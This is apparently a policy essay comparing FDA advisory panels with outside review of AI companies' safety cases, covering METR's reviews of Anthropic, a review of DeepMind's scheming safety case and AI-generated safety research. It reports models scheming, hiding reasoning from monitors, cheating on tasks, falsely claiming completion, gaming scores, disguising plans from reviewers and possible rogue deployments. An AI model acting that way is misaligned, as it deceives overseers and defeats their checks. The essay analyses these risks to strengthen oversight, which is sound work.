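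| | Advisory committee | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Standing members, plus temporary ones | People whom the FDA invites to a single event |
| Conflicts of interest | Staff screen members before the meeting | No screening before the meeting |
| Public notice | At least 15 days | A few days for the early panels |
| Public comment | At least an hour | None |
| Members' task | Discuss the FDA's questions and usually vote | Give short individual talks, without a vote |

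The hormone therapy panel met on 17 July 2025 to discuss boxed warnings, the most prominent kind of warning on a drug's label. Makary wanted the FDA to remove them. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research and attended the event, said the panelists all shared a point of view and that some stood to gain financially from the change in ways they had not formally disclosed. The FDA later removed most of the warnings on oestrogen products, a change Makary said was "based on" the panel.

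The decision may still have been right. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, credited the event with quickly drawing attention to an important topic, but thought ignoring normal procedure made any conclusion highly suspect. A panel of people who already agree with the commissioner can't warn the commissioner of a mistake. The health department described the panels as diverse, noted that anyone could watch them online, and said the full rooms proved their success, but a full room shows only that people are interested in hormone therapy.

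*Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarises an article by Daval and Kesselheim. Kesselheim is the Harvard researcher who resigned from the nervous-system panel over aducanumab. The dispute is over whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which sets rules on notice and openness, covers the recent panels. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the Act applies when an agency seeks advice from people "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals".

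The FDA says on its website that individuals on an expert panel may offer recommendations. Daval and Kesselheim suspect that the agency chose this wording to keep the panels outside the Act, and they think a court might not accept it. But FDA officials told GAO that expert panels are different from advisory committees and not subject to the Act.

The 1993 ruling gives the FDA a respectable defence, since the panelists do not deliberate together or make a joint recommendation. Makary's remark weakens that defence, because he cited the panel as a whole as the basis for a decision. Kanter told Craven that FDA-watchers generally consider the panels unlawful, but she doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing. She added that the agency might face more legal risk if it asked the experts to deliberate as a group. If so, the law gives officials a reason to avoid group deliberation, which is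 the most useful part of a meeting.

Daval and Kesselheim also argue that the FDA is not allowed to stop convening its drug panels, because the drug statute requires them to meet "regularly and at appropriate intervals". But the full sentence in the U.S. Code (2020) requires regular meetings so that a panel can take up any matter "to be reviewed by such a panel" within 60 days of the matter being ready. That reads more like a rule against delay than a minimum number of meetings, and the same statute lets the FDA skip a panel for a new drug if it gives reasons. A court might stop the agency from abandoning panels altogether, but it would probably struggle to decide how many meetings are enough.

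### Who chooses the members

The FDA normally asks for nominations in the Federal Register before it appoints members. According to GAO, FDA regulations also let the health secretary, the assistant secretary for health or the FDA commissioner appoint members. The secretary or the commissioner can remove a member for good cause, which includes a demonstrated bias that prevents objective advice. That is a sensible ground for removal, but the officials who receive the advice also decide what counts as bias.

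In March 2026 three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, a job career staff had handled before. The officials spoke anonymously, and their account doesn't show how often the White House refuses anyone. But even an unused veto can affect who is chosen, since staff have little reason to propose candidates they expect the White House to reject. Pazdur, who left the agency in December 2025 over what he saw as political interference in its science, said that political officials should have no part in choosing members.

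Concern about appointments is not new. *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* acknowledges that the agency sometimes seemed to have "stacked the deck" on ordinary panels. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, went much further in 2025 when he dismissed every member of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. Public Citizen, a fierce critic of the administration, describes most of the replacements as anti-vaccine ideologues, unqualified or both.

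An agency can also close a committee. Four FDA committees closed in 2025, including those on arthritis and medical imaging drugs. Closing the pharmaceutical science committee probably made little difference to approvals, because it had held 13 meetings between 2010 and 2021 without voting on a regulatory question. According to the official notice, the arthritis committee had met infrequently in recent years, but that is a weak reason to abolish it because the agency decides how often committees meet.

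### The panels of 2026

After July 2025, the FDA went nine months without convening a panel on a drug application. At the last meeting before the gap, members voted ten to one that the makers of Rexulti, an antipsychotic, had not shown that it worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The agency rejected the application in September. The vaccine panel met twice during the gap, but only to discuss which strains to include in upcoming vaccines.

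The gap ended on 30 April 2026, when the cancer panel met to discuss two AstraZeneca drugs. One of them, the breast cancer drug camizestrant, had delayed tumour growth, but some analysts doubted that giving it earlier produced a lasting benefit rather than one patients could have had later anyway. This was a good question for outside experts. In BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, the consultant Rob Albarano warned against reading too much into one day of meetings while the agency's leaders remained sceptical of panels.

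On 18 June the vaccine panel considered a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year. All nine members voted that its benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 50 to 64, and they were also unanimous about older adults (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). A panel could evidently still support a product that the agency had turned away, although by then the FDA had agreed to review the vaccine.

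The more troubling July meeting considered whether specialised pharmacies could make four peptides (short chains of amino acids) for wound healing, ulcerative colitis and weight loss. The FDA had banned this three years earlier over safety concerns, and nobody had rigorously tested the peptides for these uses. Since the ban, the peptides had become popular with wellness influencers and won Kennedy's support. On 23 July, narrow majorities recommended allowing all four (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

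The dispute over the panel's members began before they met. In late June, the Associated Press reported that the panel would include people who promote peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). They can have relevant experience, but when a vote is this close, changing a few members could change the result. If the FDA now lifts the ban, it will still count as having followed its advisers.

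On 30 September the agency announced a national search for new members. FDA (2026) describes two notices in the Federal Register, one for scientific and technical experts and one for consumer representatives. Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, praised the panels' "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny", a marked change from Tidmarsh's position a year earlier. Filling vacancies should make meetings easier to hold, but the new members' independence will depend on who makes the final choice.

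Brenner, who had moderated expert panels with Makary, has since become acting commissioner again, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026). Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

### Should panels vote, and should meetings be compulsory?

Califf worried that a yes-or-no vote hides uncertainty. If it does, members should often find it hard to choose. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) examined transcripts of the cancer panel from 2008 to 2022. Members explained 990 of their 1,021 votes, and only 92 explanations (9.3 per cent) mentioned any difficulty in deciding, even though the count included mild reluctance. Some members may have kept their doubts to themselves, but the problem looks much smaller than Califf's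 phrase "gladiator votes" suggests.

How often members reported difficulty varied with the wording of the question. They had an estimated 4 per cent chance of reporting difficulty when the FDA asked directly whether it should approve a drug, about 9 per cent when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and 19 per cent when it asked about withdrawing an approved use. The FDA may also have asked certain questions more often in harder cases. The most common reason for difficulty was an unconvincing analysis done after the fact, which came up in 28 of the 92 explanations. The FDA's last question on aducanumab relied on analyses of that kind.

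Members overwhelmingly want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members, and 87 per cent gave voting the highest score for importance. In a separate survey of more than 400, 95 per cent wanted to retain votes on the benefits and risks of products. People who have a vote tend to value it, so these surveys are weak evidence on whether votes improve decisions, but they suggest that members find a yes-or-no vote workable.

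Members could instead vote by rating their confidence on a scale. That would capture more of their uncertainty, but officials could more easily interpret an average of 5.8 out of 10 however they liked. Members could also be allowed to talk in private. *US FDA Advisory Panel Members' Assessment of Premarket Approval Process* cites theoretical work in which a committee conveys less useful information when the decision-maker can watch all its deliberations. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would probably forbid a private session, and the likely benefits seem too small to justify changing the law. It would be better to keep the public vote, always include a plain question about approval, and give members time to explain their answers.

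An advisory committee can't advise the FDA unless the agency holds a meeting. In 2022, Daval and colleagues proposed that the FDA publish its criteria for convening a panel and commit to consulting one on certain decisions, such as accelerated approvals. They also wanted it to release questions in advance, standardise some of them, and publicly explain any decision to reject a panel's advice. If the FDA refused, they suggested, Congress could impose these rules as minimum requirements.

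Compulsory meetings would take up time on easy cases and could delay good drugs, and Congress has already dropped one such requirement for medical devices. But a rule limited to accelerated approval looks feasible. The drug centre has approved roughly eight drugs a year by that route since 1992, and its panels held 50 meetings in 2012.

If such a rule required only that each drug go to a panel at some point, aducanumab would have satisfied it. The rule would have to require a panel to consider the surrogate endpoint itself, even if officials switched the drug to another approval pathway late in the review.

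## How outsiders now review AI companies' safety evidence

AI companies control outside review of their safety evidence more tightly than the FDA controls its advisory committees. The FDA is separate from the drug's sponsor, whereas a company that builds an advanced AI system usually prepares the evidence, chooses the reviewer and decides whether to go ahead. In the aducanumab case, the equivalent would have been Biogen choosing the committee and approving its own drug.

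The evidence is usually either a safety case or a risk report. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Readers should be able to trace each of its conclusions to particular tests or facts. A risk report is a company's published assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. Risk reports tend to be less structured, though a good one contains much the same kind of argument.

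Many of the published reviews so far concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The reviewer is METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI systems.

### METR's first review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) puts the risk of sabotage by two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, at very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend and so contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a flaw in code or corrupting safety research. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

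METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes ten weeks of exchanges with Anthropic. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, a version with its planned redactions, a draft of the internal review and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour. The redactions were small and mostly covered training methods and differences between models. METR thought they were justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise the withheld information about how much more capable the new models might be. Anthropic added some of this to the public version.

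METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about the models' written reasoning. These models often work through a problem in text before they act, and monitors read that text for signs of bad intentions. If a company penalises suspicious reasoning during training, a model may learn to stop writing it down without changing what it does. Anthropic first answered that its training had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

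That exchange alone may well have justified the review. METR had no power over Anthropic, but it asked a good question, and the company turned out to have made a mistake about its own model that an ordinary reader of the report could not have found.

METR planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. The review therefore depended heavily on Anthropic being honest and careful.

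An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Some of those 12 are new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appear. This is a good sign that Anthropic is willing to listen, but a resolved issue counts the same whether Anthropic clarified a sentence or added new evidence.

The main remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could have learned to pursue a bad goal, or to recognise a test, without ever reasoning about it in text. METR thought it could have, but still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models weren't very capable, a reason that gets weaker as models improve.

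### Reviewing a model already on sale

In March 2026 METR finished reviewing a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version, and a second review covers a revision Anthropic shared on 3 March. The reviewers had the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

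METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly doubted Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to show whether the model pursues unintended goals. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested it might have missed more.

METR added that it was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence, but the company could supply it only by releasing the model before the review was complete. FDA panels normally consider a new drug before it goes on sale. A review that relies on a safe release can help with the next model but can't prevent a dangerous release of the current one.

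### How a risk report changed under review

The May 2026 review shows most directly what a company changes in response to advice. It concerned a different danger, that AI systems might take over research and development and speed up the creation of dangerous technology, including better AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little such risk because it couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

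Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for the results to be very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists many objections to this survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 1 in 1,000, so even a unanimous result would be compatible with a large risk. Employees read in the survey's introduction that the company would use it to rule the higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could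 have encouraged reassuring answers. METR also doubted that employees could judge such things well, because its earlier experiments had found that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers suggested low risk. Correcting only the high answers makes the survey more reassuring, even if every correction is accurate, because any mistakenly low answers remain. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

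Anthropic then wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but that doesn't show the person would have answered no.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. In the original version, METR reviewed the report as it stood, counted the missing answer as a significant issue and criticised how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the passage, so it dropped this issue and a minor one and found no problem with the presentation. Anyone who read only the updated version could have missed that there had been a mistake. METR published both and recommended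 the original.

The correction made the report more accurate but did little to strengthen its argument. METR's objections to the survey's wording, size and range of answers all stayed in the updated version, because Anthropic could not resolve them without running a better survey or finding other evidence.

METR judged the evidence inadequate but the conclusion right. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

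METR found that Anthropic's evidence fell short. If the FDA found the same about a drug, it would have to refuse the application, even if the drug worked, but METR's finding had no comparable consequence.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it, and it asked for no redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

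### Four companies at once

Also in May, METR published a broader assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that did not start from any company's own report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR considered whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow within months as the models improved.

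None of the companies had the right to approve the report, which was a clear improvement on the earlier reviews. But METR let them withdraw without public notice before they approved the use of their private information. They could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR was unusually frank about how much it needed the companies' goodwill. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is a more serious problem because customers and regulators would want to know which company is the most careless. An FDA panel also depends on the agency to convene it, but its members have other careers and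 can harshly criticize both the agency and the sponsor, as several did over aducanumab.

### The redactions of November 2026

METR's access grew unevenly over the following months. In September, METR (2026) contributed a short assessment to the launch documents for Claude Mythos 5.1, this time before the model's release. METR had scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model. It wrote the first draft, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final wording.

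*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. After the company commented, the reviewers made small changes to the wording and improved part of their method.

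METR's assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and put in roughly six person-months of work. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

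METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was a combined benchmark score, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

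Readers have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers write that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

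Anthropic has a good reason to redact the evidence if it shows how to speed up AI research, since publishing it could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't separate the two motives.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text. The company declined on 4 December, again because the material was commercially sensitive. Byrne asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). The request seems reasonable, because commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold a document from legislators who promise not to publish it than to withhold it from the public. Drug companies also keep trade secrets out of FDA panels' public documents, but the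 government's reviewers see them.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day in November, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public about this speed-up in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible.

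METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the company's public wording, "less than two". That wording was consistent with the central estimate but gave a false impression of how far the company was from the threshold of two. The measurement was too uncertain for anyone to say confidently whether the true figure was above or below two.

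METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had raised a related objection in May, arguing that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced human researchers altogether.

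Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Byrne notes that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions about the speed-up. The review's contribution to the filing is unclear, but it would have been awkward for the company to keep saying it had not met the threshold after METR published its review.

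METR could notice the gap only because Anthropic had shown it the private version. A reviewer who saw only the public report would have had no reason to suspect that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant a factor of 1.97.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too close to the company and too small, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

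Under the FDA's rules, METR would do well on the financial test because it takes no payment for these reviews, but it would probably need an appearance authorization because of its social ties. At the FDA, an official who does not work for the sponsor decides whether to grant one. In these AI reviews, Anthropic makes that judgement when it chooses the reviewer, and METR makes it when it assigns staff.

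Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) sets out the new arrangement and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

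These terms answer part of the criticism Gyges made a month earlier. METR's November reviews also make it hard to argue that METR is too friendly with Anthropic to contradict it. Gyges's point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can dismiss the team, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

### A review without the company's help

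Six reviewers took a very different approach to a safety case from Google DeepMind. They came from a volunteer-style taskforce at Arcadia Impact, City St George's, University of London, and the non-profit SaferAI. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in all. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they report having little contact with the company beyond a clarification at the start and a chance for it to comment on a draft near the end.

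The safety case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm this way: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. It used tests to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers praised DeepMind for laying out the argument so clearly and publishing the tests, but they challenged the claim that a model would need both abilities.

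DeepMind justified requiring so much stealth by arguing that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this claim and offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

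The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur would get past ordinary checks. But a harmful change that passes those checks by accident could presumably also pass them if someone made it deliberately. A bigger problem is that DeepMind's safety case does not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that $1 billion, so only CrowdStrike meets the definition. In other work, DeepMind had described severe harm as enough "to significantly harm humanity", and by that standard even CrowdStrike might not qualify.

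The reviewers also could not tell what decision the safety case was for. DeepMind might have used it when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, or it might have been a research exercise. They did not know whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and control of products such as Android and Gmail. The same model could be safe enough for a few teams but not for the whole company. The safety case also had no stated expiry date, although it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was working to improve.

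The reviewers did not need an invitation, and nobody at DeepMind could veto their review. This independence also meant that they often could not tell whether DeepMind had withheld a document or the document did not exist. They could find a gap in the published reasoning, but they could not have discovered a wrong answer about training the way METR did in 2025.

### Levels of assurance and the White House accord

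*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences explicit. At the first level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. The third and fourth levels require progressively stronger checks, and at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the top two as not yet feasible.

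METR's early reviews look like the first level, and its embedded team looks closer to the second. Neither would reliably catch a company that was trying to deceive its reviewers.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. These rules are sensible, although several of the people proposing them work for organisations that do such reviews, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

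Another of their proposals is that findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. METR's November review shows why this matters. It appeared 113 days after the mid-July date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, that delay was equivalent to

113 × 1.9 ≈ 215 days,

or about seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

The US government has also started to ask AI companies for voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December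 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Oddly, the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An early start is still better than none, and an auditor's task would be easy to adjust afterwards. The bigger problem is that the December deadline is only for hiring an auditor, so a company could meet it before any auditor has looked at a model.

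### Compared with an FDA panel

| | FDA panel | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Outside review of DeepMind's safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes it | The FDA | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | The reviewers |
| Who picks the members | The FDA | Anthropic picks METR, and METR assigns its staff | The reviewers |
| Conflict rules | Federal law, with screening by FDA staff | Contract terms and METR's own disclosures | No official screening |
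| Access to raw data | Members can request anything the agency has | From a single internal report to employee-like access | Published material and a brief clarification |
| Is the verdict public? | Yes, with each member's vote | Yes, subject to redactions and, under older agreements, a veto | Yes |
| Who decides | The FDA | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Who else can refuse | Insurers, hospitals, doctors and foreign regulators | Customers, for released models | Customers, for released models |

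One large advantage METR has over an FDA panel is time. Panel members read a briefing document and meet for a day, while METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could follow up on odd answers. With that much time, the aducanumab panel probably would not have complained about presenters running down the clock.

A panel shows disagreement more clearly than METR, which normally publishes a single institutional view. Eleven named people voted on aducanumab and explained their votes in public, so outsiders could see who doubted what. Brinsa writes that "most" of the staff who worked on the November assessment judged that progress had about doubled, but doesn't say what the others thought.

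The last row of the table may matter most. The aducanumab vote had much of its effect through those who were free to refuse the drug, above all Medicare. A business that reads a critical review of an AI model can likewise decline to buy the model. But several of METR's reviews cover the work AI systems do inside the company that built them, such as writing code and running experiments. This use has no outside customer, so the company can continue it even if the review convinces every reader that it should stop.

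## What advisory and binding review would each achieve for AI-generated safety research

AI-generated safety research consists of experiments, analyses and safety arguments about AI systems, produced largely by AI. It is fast and cheap, and companies will probably rely on it more when deciding whether a new model is safe to use. An outside panel could review this research much as FDA panels review drug trials. The panel's usefulness would depend on whether it can spot mistakes and on who can ignore it when it does.

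### Why the research is hard to check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they had no hidden aims. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The paper sets aside the more obvious worry that an AI system might sabotage safety research on purpose.

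Research tasks differ in how easily people can tell whether the answer is right. A "crisp" task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts agree on the result. On a "fuzzy" task, reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong. Safety assessments depend on several of these, including deciding what a test of today's model implies about a more capable one.

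Human researchers get such tasks wrong too, but an AI system's errors may be harder to find, partly because of how developers train it. If people reward research that looks right, the system learns to avoid the errors they notice and keeps making the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human work might not think to check the file names.

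Volume makes this worse. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, of which staff read about 50. AI systems may also eventually produce safety arguments that no human can follow, and a panel could not find any errors in them however long it had.

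The hardest problem for a panel may be that AI-generated results are likely to share the same mistakes, because the systems behind them share training data and methods. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming. Suppose that a panel starts with even odds, and that each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become

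2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

so the probability of scheming is about 0.1 per cent. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption and are really worth only one paper, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 33 per cent. The panel could read every paper, find no mistake in any of them, and still be far too confident. FDA officials made a related mistake with aducanumab when they used the doubtful result of the EMERGE trial to support the link between plaque and benefit.

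Most of this is argument rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues do cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. People caught those errors, but nobody has a count of the errors that reviewers miss, since those are by definition undetected.

### What a panel could judge

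AI systems already do well on the well-defined part of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying harmful requests that use a trick to bypass safeguards. Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent had up to 48 hours to propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, see its scores on three to five benchmarks, and try again.

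For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, the agents also had little to beat, since no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Still, luck is a poor explanation for the agents' other results. Their leading methods also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

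A panel could review this kind of work well because members could rerun a winning method in half an hour and try it on a benchmark of their own. The agents also had to write up each method before they saw its result, and software blocked later edits. A rule like that would have prevented Biogen from presenting its explanation of the ENGAGE trial as a prediction.

The panel would still need help reviewing so many methods. The agents produced 1,601, and a reviewer who spent one day on each would need more than six working years. Chen and colleagues instead used AI monitors, and these caught cheating in 39 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the monitors may have missed other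 cheating.

Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research without a benchmark. A panel's verdict would be worth less there too.

| Type of work | What a panel could do | Value of its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code, proofs and benchmark scores | Rerun or check them | High |
| A new training method | Test it on hidden benchmarks and larger models | Fairly high |
| A claim about how a stronger model will behave | Look for rival explanations and compare earlier predictions with what happened | Moderate |
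| A safety case that combines many results | Look for assumptions they share | Moderate, and lower as the results multiply |
| An argument that no human can follow | Refuse to rely on it | None on whether it is correct |

The highest-stakes decisions mostly depend on the third and fourth rows. The aducanumab case had a milder version of this difficulty, because judging two conflicting trials was easier than judging whether plaque loss predicts benefit.

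### How far the drug comparison holds

The aducanumab panel could at least judge the drug on a scale of symptoms that Biogen had chosen in advance. Alignment researchers have no such scale, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then have to judge what the results imply about a model's behaviour in untested situations.

They also have to show that something is absent. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts this with ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do. A small calculation illustrates the difficulty. If a model gets through 3,000 independent tests without a dangerous act, one can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, because

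0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

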